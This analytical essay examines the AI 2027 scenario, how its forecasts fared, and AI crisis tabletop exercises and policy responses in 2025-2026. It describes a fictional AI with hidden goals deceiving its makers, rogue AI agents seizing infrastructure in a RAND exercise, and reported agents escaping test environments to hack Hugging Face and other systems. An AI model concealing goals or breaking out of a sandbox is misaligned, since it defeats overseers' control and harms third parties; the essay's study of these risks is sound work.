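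The authors prefer the slowdown decision to the race decision, but they warn that neither ending is a recommendation. *AI 2027* described a problem in detail but gave readers in government no proposal, leaving what Kingdon calls the policy stream nearly empty. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out how the United States and China could agree to slow AI development. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, stress that the plan is a proposal, not a prediction.

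### The price of detail

Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 per cent. If each step has a 90 per cent chance, it is about 35 per cent.

People often think a scenario is more likely when it has more detail. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. On average, the second group gave a higher probability, although relations could also break off without an invasion.

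Lifland thought the particular goals that the AI develops in the story had perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance of being right, but the authors made themselves choose something specific. He also pointed out that a writer who picks the most likely event at every step ends up with a future that is too calm. An extraordinary event with a 3 per cent chance of happening each month probably won't happen in any given month, but it has about a 52 per cent chance of happening at least once in two years.

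An 11 per cent chance for the whole story is also a poor reason to ignore its warning, which does not depend on every step. AI could become dangerous without a Chinese theft or a leak to a newspaper. The argument depends mainly on three claims: AI can take over AI research, progress then speeds up sharply, and developers fail to notice or correct a system with the wrong goals. If each had an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 51 per cent. People who reject *AI 2027* usually give at least one of these claims a much lower probability, and that disagreement matters far more than any disagreement about the espionage.

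### Dates that moved both ways

The year in the title caused more trouble than any other detail. When the authors published the scenario, 2027 was roughly the most likely single year in their forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at practically all mental work. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving, were later, so they thought AGI would probably arrive after 2027.

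AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists how the medians of two authors moved.

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

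The delay came partly from mistakes in the group's forecasting model, which outside critics had pointed out, and partly from slower progress than the authors had expected.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims that AGI is close, treated the later dates as an admission of failure. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he repeated his complaint that the scenario was "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He also called such stories practically marketing for AI companies, because investors will pay more if they think AGI is imminent. According to Marcus, Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, was angry and felt that the authors had misled him.

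The authors replied that they had never been confident about 2027. In November 2025 they added a note saying so to the top of the scenario. Two months later they complained, correctly, that newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing their old most likely year with their new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030, and he had mentioned 2028 from the start. Alexander subtitled his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

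The authors chose the title *AI 2027*, and Lifland accepted that it had led people to concentrate on the date. The precise year probably helped the scenario find readers, but it later gave a White House adviser an easy reason to dismiss the scenario. Marcus's broader claim, that American policy and investment had been built around a fantasy, overstates the influence of *AI 2027*. Before it came out, the heads of the largest AI companies had already predicted AGI within five years, and they had their own access to investors and presidents.

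The forecasts had been moving later, but in April 2026 AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Lifland's median moved by a similar amount. They had seen faster growth in the length of programming tasks that AI could complete, and had been impressed by new coding systems. In August they moved their forecasts slightly earlier again.

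### How the predictions stand in late 2026

The AI Futures Project has twice graded the predictions in its scenario *AI 2027*. In February 2026, its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* estimated that measurable progress during 2025 had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The best score on a widely used programming test was 74.5 per cent in mid-2025, compared with a predicted 85 per cent. However, OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. In August 2026, the project put the overall pace at 70 to 90 per cent of that predicted. It calculated that at 75 per cent, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

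These percentages depend on how the authors combine their measures. In February they averaged whole categories, such as revenue and computing power. Averaging the individual predictions instead would have given 75 per cent, and taking their median 84 per cent. The authors also had an interest in a good grade, but they published a spreadsheet that others can check.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) is a useful comparison because the company's forecasters, who had helped with the original estimates, were more sceptical from the beginning and found the scenario far-fetched. A year later one of them described an unnerving number of parallels with real events. In the story, an AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to program. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic kept a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release after it found thousands of serious software flaws.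 The company's researchers traced this skill to general improvements in programming and reasoning. The forecaster moved the predicted date for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031, still much later than in the scenario.

The scenario's largest miss about 2026 concerns China. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges its AI companies' research in the middle of that year and puts most of its new chips into one enormous site. The authors concluded in August that this had apparently not happened, though they had been about right that Chinese models would trail the best American ones by six months. FutureSearch took China's small part in events so far as evidence against a major role later. This weakens the argument for racing more than the warning about loss of control, because OpenBrain's rush depends on a close Chinese rival and Agent-4's hidden goals do not. However, a close American competitor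 could create the same pressure, and the authors found that the leading American companies were within about two months of one another.

*AI 2027* described its predictions for the years after 2026 as much more speculative. A good forecasting record on revenue and programming makes it more believable that AI could soon automate AI research. It is much weaker evidence about whether such an AI would deceive its makers, and no evidence about whether it would kill them. Most of the frightening events in the scenario are set after December 2026.

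### Yudkowsky's objection to fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned about dangerous AI for more than two decades, but he also wrote one of the best-known objections to using stories as evidence of the danger. In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he complained that people responded to his arguments by bringing up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Storytellers choose events that will hold an audience, so films about rebellious or friendly machines are not evidence of how real ones will behave.

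Yudkowsky added that stories cannot express uncertainty, because a forecaster can give an event a 30 per cent chance but a storyteller has to decide whether it happens. People also tend to start from a story they know and adjust it a little, even when they know it is fiction. They may then debate whether robots would look like the ones in a film and never consider the many futures that films haven't shown.

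All of this applies to *Dead Reckoning*. It applies less to *AI 2027*, which was meant to be accurate and included predictions that others could check, with probabilities published alongside the story. But many readers will remember the story and skip the probabilities. Lifland was disappointed that so few people wrote good alternative scenarios, which suggests that readers did start from this one and stay close to it.

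Yudkowsky accepts some uses of fiction. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares used a story about an invented AI called Sable to illustrate an argument they made separately. A story can show that a chain of events is coherent and help a reader notice a missing step, but the reasons for thinking the events are likely have to come from somewhere else.

### One story or several

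Planners often write several scenarios so that nobody mistakes one for a forecast. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, takes this approach. In one of its futures, AI spreads slowly through the economy because each use needs customisation, security checks and staff training. Investors lose patience, and money for huge new training sites runs out. CFG contrasts sets of scenarios, such as those climate researchers use, with the single story Kokotajlo wrote in 2021.

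*AI 2027* has two endings, but they share every event up to October 2027, including very fast progress and an AI with dangerous goals. An official who reads both learns how much one decision might matter in that world, but not what to do if progress stalls or if the danger comes from criminals using AI.

Having several scenarios lets officials look for measures that would help in most of them. Better protection against the theft of AI models, for example, would be useful whether progress takes two years or twenty. Emergency powers to stop a training run would be valuable in *AI 2027* but might never be needed in the scenario where the money runs out. But a set of scenarios is harder to prove wrong, and readers can choose the one that requires the least of them. Kokotajlo and his colleagues could measure how far reality had fallen behind their story because they had committed to one. A government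 could use a set of scenarios to choose its policies and a detailed story with dates to notice early that one of them is starting to happen.

### Testing warnings on AI experts

Lifland hoped that a concrete scenario would feel more real to readers than an abstract argument. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested a similar idea on people who know AI well. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading one of four texts.

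Field assigned the texts at random. One was a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Another was a calmer argument by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, and a third was an older essay about dangerous technologies in general by the computer scientist Bill Joy. The comparison group read a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction or AGI.

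The experts became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Field also found no significant difference between the texts. Readers rated Russell's argument the most convincing. One expert, asked what was wrong with the text they had read, complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Field thinks the experts already had firm and coherent views that a short text could not shift. That would match the weak results for science funding, where people had also made up their minds. But only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. With groups that small, the study could easily have missed even an effect as large as the one that personal stories had on attitudes to satellite security. The experts who chose to answer may also have been unusually interested in AI safety, and Field did not check their opinions again later.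 His results are a reason to doubt that a vivid story will quickly win over AI researchers, but they cannot rule out an effect, and they are weak evidence of how a vice president would respond.

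## AI crisis exercises and real AI incidents, 2025 to 2026

A tabletop exercise requires officials to recommend a response within an hour or two, in front of colleagues who may disagree, whereas they can read a scenario such as *AI 2027* without deciding anything. The first American federal exercise on an AI security incident took place in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Virginia. More than 50 specialists, including people from OpenAI and Nvidia, took part in the four-hour exercise, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). They worked on existing threats. SecurityWeek reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency planned a second exercise to test a playbook for such incidents.

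In April 2025, players in a simulation at a Washington symposium had to respond to unclear intelligence that a leading AI company might have lost control of a system. One player said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for anything like it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025).

### How a "Day After" exercise works

RAND, which ran some of the first political war games in the 1950s, has held the largest published series of AI crisis exercises. It based them on its older "Day After" format. A session lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Between ten and sixteen people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

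In the first turn, a specialist briefs the players, who ask questions, discuss the options and recommend a response. In the second turn, the crisis usually gets worse and the players decide again. They then review their first decisions. In some sessions they also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis. Notetakers record what the players disagreed about, which capabilities they wanted and which plans nobody had written. RAND compares the notes from several sessions and publishes an after-action report.

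This design reflects a prediction that American policy on artificial general intelligence will develop through crises. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infinite Potential* that the technology's effects are too uncertain for the government to deal with mainly in advance, so they want officials to have plans ready when a crisis comes. In Kingdon's terms, they are trying to supply proposals for a policy window that a real crisis will open. Dark Winter's designers, by contrast, wanted to shock people into acting before an attack.

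### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Smith and colleagues ran their Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months starting in spring 2025, with different players each time, and published the results that October. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. Twenty-six people die in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that no human controls. The agents have spread around the world and started to seize factories, and their goals are unknown.

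The 50 participants were 17 current or former government officials, some of them very senior, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied widely between groups. The fourth consisted entirely of current and former officials, while the third had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. The exercise therefore included some people who could act, but most participants could only advise.

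Players struggled to work out who had launched the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to stop China from moving against Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. A government that wrongly blamed China could mobilise against the country whose cooperation it needed most. Some players looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

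The second difficulty was that players in all four runs wanted to shut down infected machines but did not know which machines were most vulnerable, how to work with the companies that ran them, or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. When they wanted to protect the most vulnerable infrastructure, they had to start from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. In two runs, some players also argued that civilians might have to destroy dangerous robots, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

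They asked for a quick way to analyse an unfamiliar AI system, probably with help from AI companies, as well as backup systems and secure communications. They also wanted a written plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines, and a private channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI.

Some of these requests came almost directly from the script. The designers hid the attacker's identity in the first turn, so the players wanted better ways to identify attackers. The agents in the second turn did not communicate, so the players asked for an analysis of the agents' psychology. The players' conflicting plans for China are more informative, because the script did not specify how to respond to each suspect.

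Smith and colleagues also did not assign costs to the requests, so players did not have to choose between them. They suggest running the scenario again with players who already have some of the capabilities the first groups requested. That would be a better test, because a capability players ask for may not help them.

RAND used the same format on a larger scale for a scenario about AI and biological weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 participants dealt with a pandemic that began when somebody accidentally released an AI-generated virus. The participants most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. These would also help against natural outbreaks, so a health ministry could justify buying them without believing the scenario.

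### Three European cabinets

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

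The crisis concerns FlowGPT, an invented AI model whose developer has received public money and political support. In the first turn, criminals use FlowGPT for a wave of cyberattacks, and the government can at least pressure the developer. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards. This model is "open-weight", meaning anyone can download and run it, so the government has no company to pressure.

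The officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis or an ordinary operational problem. Acting against FlowGPT's developer was awkward because it would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. The officials also could not reliably judge the model's risks themselves and depended on what the developer chose to tell them. Their negotiations with other governments were too slow.

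They asked for thresholds, agreed in advance, for deciding when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. They also wanted their own technical experts, a review of how exposed important systems were, and international arrangements that could start quickly. Shamir and colleagues add that governments could use public funding and purchasing to get more information from developers.

The requested agreement on thresholds would help only if officials could quickly measure whether a threshold had been crossed, for example by counting the hospitals or banks that had stopped working. They would argue over whether a vaguer threshold, such as "a serious AI incident", had been met. In the Cold War game that Schelling recalled, a similar agreement mostly caused arguments about which stage applied.

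During the simulation, the officials also discussed how to use the crisis to get money and political support for lasting improvements, which they expected to be easier to make after a disaster.

### What Intelligence Rising adds

Researchers in Britain and the United States have been developing the game Intelligence Rising since 2018. It covers the years before something goes wrong, whereas RAND's exercises begin afterwards. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

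Usually two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn covers about two years. Every team chooses a couple of policy actions and divides its research effort, partly in secret, and a facilitator then works out what happens. The companies move towards AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. If a team deploys such a system, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe, and earlier safety research improves the odds.

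In the games, governments usually reacted to harm from the last generation of AI while companies were already building the next. Sometimes a government took strong action on safety early and then moved on to other goals, much as British ministers lost interest in pandemic planning after Exercise Cygnus. In the few games where countries agreed to slow AI development or to build the most advanced AI together, someone often cheated.

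At the last decision in almost every game, the facilitator explicitly told the team about to deploy the most advanced AI that they could wait because of safety concerns. No team chose to wait, although many of the players worked in AI safety or were training to. Some groups did pause development earlier, and their games tended to end better.

These results are better evidence of how players choose than of what their choices would lead to. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They also co-wrote the paper and, as facilitators, judged how most actions turned out, so a better ending after a pause partly reflects their view of pauses. Nobody forced a team to deploy, but the teams had victory conditions and had spent hours trying to be first. An executive with shareholders and a competitor two months behind might feel a similar pressure,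 but would also face lawyers and regulators, and could die if the deployment went wrong.

### What players did afterwards

None of these reports measured whether policy changed. RAND's notetakers recorded what players said during the sessions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues believe the game can greatly change players' beliefs, but describe this as the facilitators' impression. Players complete surveys before and after the game, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page from CSER, the Cambridge research centre that helped create it. Those surveys could show whether players changed their minds, but not whether they later changed a budget or a law.

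The game also had a limited chance of doing so. Of the 38 games held outside conferences, four were for AI companies, seven for think tanks and charities, and most of the rest for students, academics and trainees. The list has no category for governments, though officials may have attended some sessions.

An American army exercise comes closest to having a documented effect. Officers and technology executives worked through a severe cyberattack set in 2027, and two days later the army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, discussed the results with reporters. Breaking Defense reported that the exercise had led the army to consider a "risk continuum" policy, which would let defensive AI agents act with less human involvement in wartime. Because a named official discussed the results so soon, this is good evidence that the exercise influenced officials' thinking, although the army was only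 considering the policy.

Players in Robot Insurgency might have found this policy alarming. Waiting for a person to approve each step looks like a weakness in a scenario about a fast human enemy, but it could be the main protection in one about rogue agents. An official who had attended only one of the two exercises could have learned the wrong general rule.

On 21 July 2026, members of Congress from two House committees took part in an exercise at the invitation of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the think tank where Dark Winter began. They had to defend American transport networks during a simulated crisis over Taiwan. An AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 past cyber operations played China. It first attacked West Coast ports. When the players protected the main transport hubs, it also attacked the logistics software that the ports and the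 military relied on.

CSIS's *Red Kraken* asks Congress to renew a law on sharing information about cyberattacks and to pass bills to fund local defences. Unlike most participants in such exercises, the players could vote for these measures. But one of the bills dated from June, before the exercise, and the report does not say what any of them did next. It opens with a real break-in that OpenAI had just disclosed, presumably because this was more persuasive than a game.

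### Rehearsing the backlash

The Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on 9 October that leading executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through how the public and politicians might turn on them after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

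The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the November elections and try to shut AI down quickly. Much of the preparation consisted of briefing members of Congress. The executives did not think regulation could pass at the time, but they wanted to influence the laws politicians would turn to after a disaster. OpenAI said it held "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios and did not treat any of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

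A simulated attack can prepare a company for backlash without helping it prevent harm. Suppose an AI company spends a day on a scenario in which its agents escape from a test and stop a bank's payments. If it invites the engineers who run its tests, they may leave with a list of network connections to cut, which would make the attack less likely. Its lobbyists may instead leave with a draft bill and a list of senators to call, which would not reduce the risk of the attack.

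The lobbyists' version has a reasonable defence. Congress may turn to existing proposals after a disaster, as it did with the USA PATRIOT Act. Legislators who understand AI before a crisis may write a better law during one, and the companies know more about their systems than anyone else. But a company has an interest in which proposals are ready, and would probably favour a rule it found acceptable over one that protected the public better but cost more.

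Curi's report does not show that the companies neglected prevention. OpenAI's exercises may well cover prevention, but the company has not said what it changed as a result.

### What prompted the measures of 2026

Several measures on AI followed one another in 2026. For some of them the people responsible gave a clear reason.

| Date | Measure | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | Demonstrated capability |
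| June | Executive order on early government access to new models | Probably demonstrated capability |
| 12 June | Commerce Department makes Anthropic withdraw two models | Unclear |
| July | OpenAI pauses model training | Actual incident |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Actual incident |
| December (planned) | European Commission investigates OpenAI and Anthropic | Actual incidents |

Anthropic restricted Mythos because the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave the model to companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Cisco so that they could test their own products first. Axios' *Behind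 the Curtain* (2026) pointed out that no regulator had forced Anthropic to restrict it.

The government's reasons in June are harder to establish. The order set up a voluntary system giving the government up to 30 days of early access to new models, according to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further, using export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes an analysis that calls the result a licensing system in practice. That month the department also cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for wide release after weeks of testing, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*.

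Mythos is the most likely reason for the order, though this is an inference from timing. Officials had spent the previous two months discussing it and similar models. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that the two companies had given House committee staff classified briefings on their new models in April. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about the system, according to The Information.

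A real incident followed in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A security test is a kind of simulation, so a simulated attack had turned into a real one. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (quoted in Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable*, 2026).

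OpenAI paused its model training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The remark suggests that no preparedness exercise had affected him in the same way, though he may not have attended OpenAI's.

The later measures are also based on actual incidents. California's lawsuit alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on that claim. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had left test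 environments and hacked other systems.

Exercises could affect what counts as "foreseeable", because a company that has rehearsed an escape by its own agents will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected one. This might encourage companies to fix the problems they find, but it might also lead their lawyers to advise against recording them.

### Capability as a third kind of trigger

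The Mythos restriction falls between simulated and real crises because it concerned a demonstrated capability. This is when a real system does something dangerous while its makers still control it and before anybody has suffered serious harm. There were no victims, but nobody could dismiss the danger as fiction, because Mythos found flaws in software that people were using and the software's makers could check each flaw themselves.

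Vice President JD Vance's behaviour allows a rough comparison between the effects of a scenario and those of a real model. He took no known action after reading *AI 2027*, but after Mythos he held a conference call with Altman, Elon Musk and other technology executives, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*. The scenario's fictional AI also becomes a good hacker, so reading it may have prepared him to take Mythos seriously, but he acted when a real model had that ability.

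Demonstrations do not always prompt action. After testers broke into the Defense Intelligence Agency's system in 1972, the Defense Department did little until 1981. Officials could keep that system out of use and postpone the wider problem. In 2026, by contrast, Anthropic had a model ready to sell and other companies were close behind, so somebody had to make a decision within weeks.

### Did the exercises prepare the responses?

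There is some reason to think that the exercises influenced policy. In 2025 RAND's players wanted the government to be able to analyse AI models quickly with the companies' help, and a year later the government arranged early access to those models. RAND had invited several departments, including Commerce, which later handled the testing of GPT-5.6. The players also wanted ways to shut down compromised machines, and by October 2026 two members of the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, had introduced a bill to require a "kill switch" for advanced AI.

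These similarities are weak evidence, because the ideas were older than the exercises. President Biden's 2023 order had already required AI developers to share safety test results with the government, and people have proposed off switches for AI for decades. The European exercises cannot explain the June order, since their results came out on 1 July. No published document cites an exercise as a reason for any of the measures in the table.

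The dates fit real events much better than they fit the exercises. The restriction of Mythos, OpenAI's pause, the lawsuit and the European plans each followed a particular capability or incident that the people responsible named. They would almost certainly have happened even if nobody had held an exercise.

But events did not settle what the responses should be. After the July break-in, six members of the House called for independent security audits before the release of the most powerful models. Other politicians proposed a pause in development or a ban on superintelligence. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes AI companies' competing plans as "thought exercises" that had suddenly become an urgent policy fight. Crisis exercises may have influenced which of these ideas individual officials preferred, or taught them whom to call. Some government exercises are secret, so the public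 record probably understates their effect.

The tools officials had ready mattered a great deal, and they were mostly legal ones. The Commerce Department already had export controls, California could go to court, and the European Commission had gained powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August under a law passed two years earlier. Congress would have needed to pass a new law, and in October the executives Curi described still thought it had no chance of doing so.

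Existing powers do not necessarily suit the danger. The agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests, and a review in the 30 days before a model's release could easily come too late to prevent such a break-in. In Europe, some lawyers argue that a research exemption means the law does not cover such tests, The Next Web reported in October. A two-hour exercise could have exposed that problem if the organisers had set the accident inside a company's test system and asked the players which law allowed them to step in.
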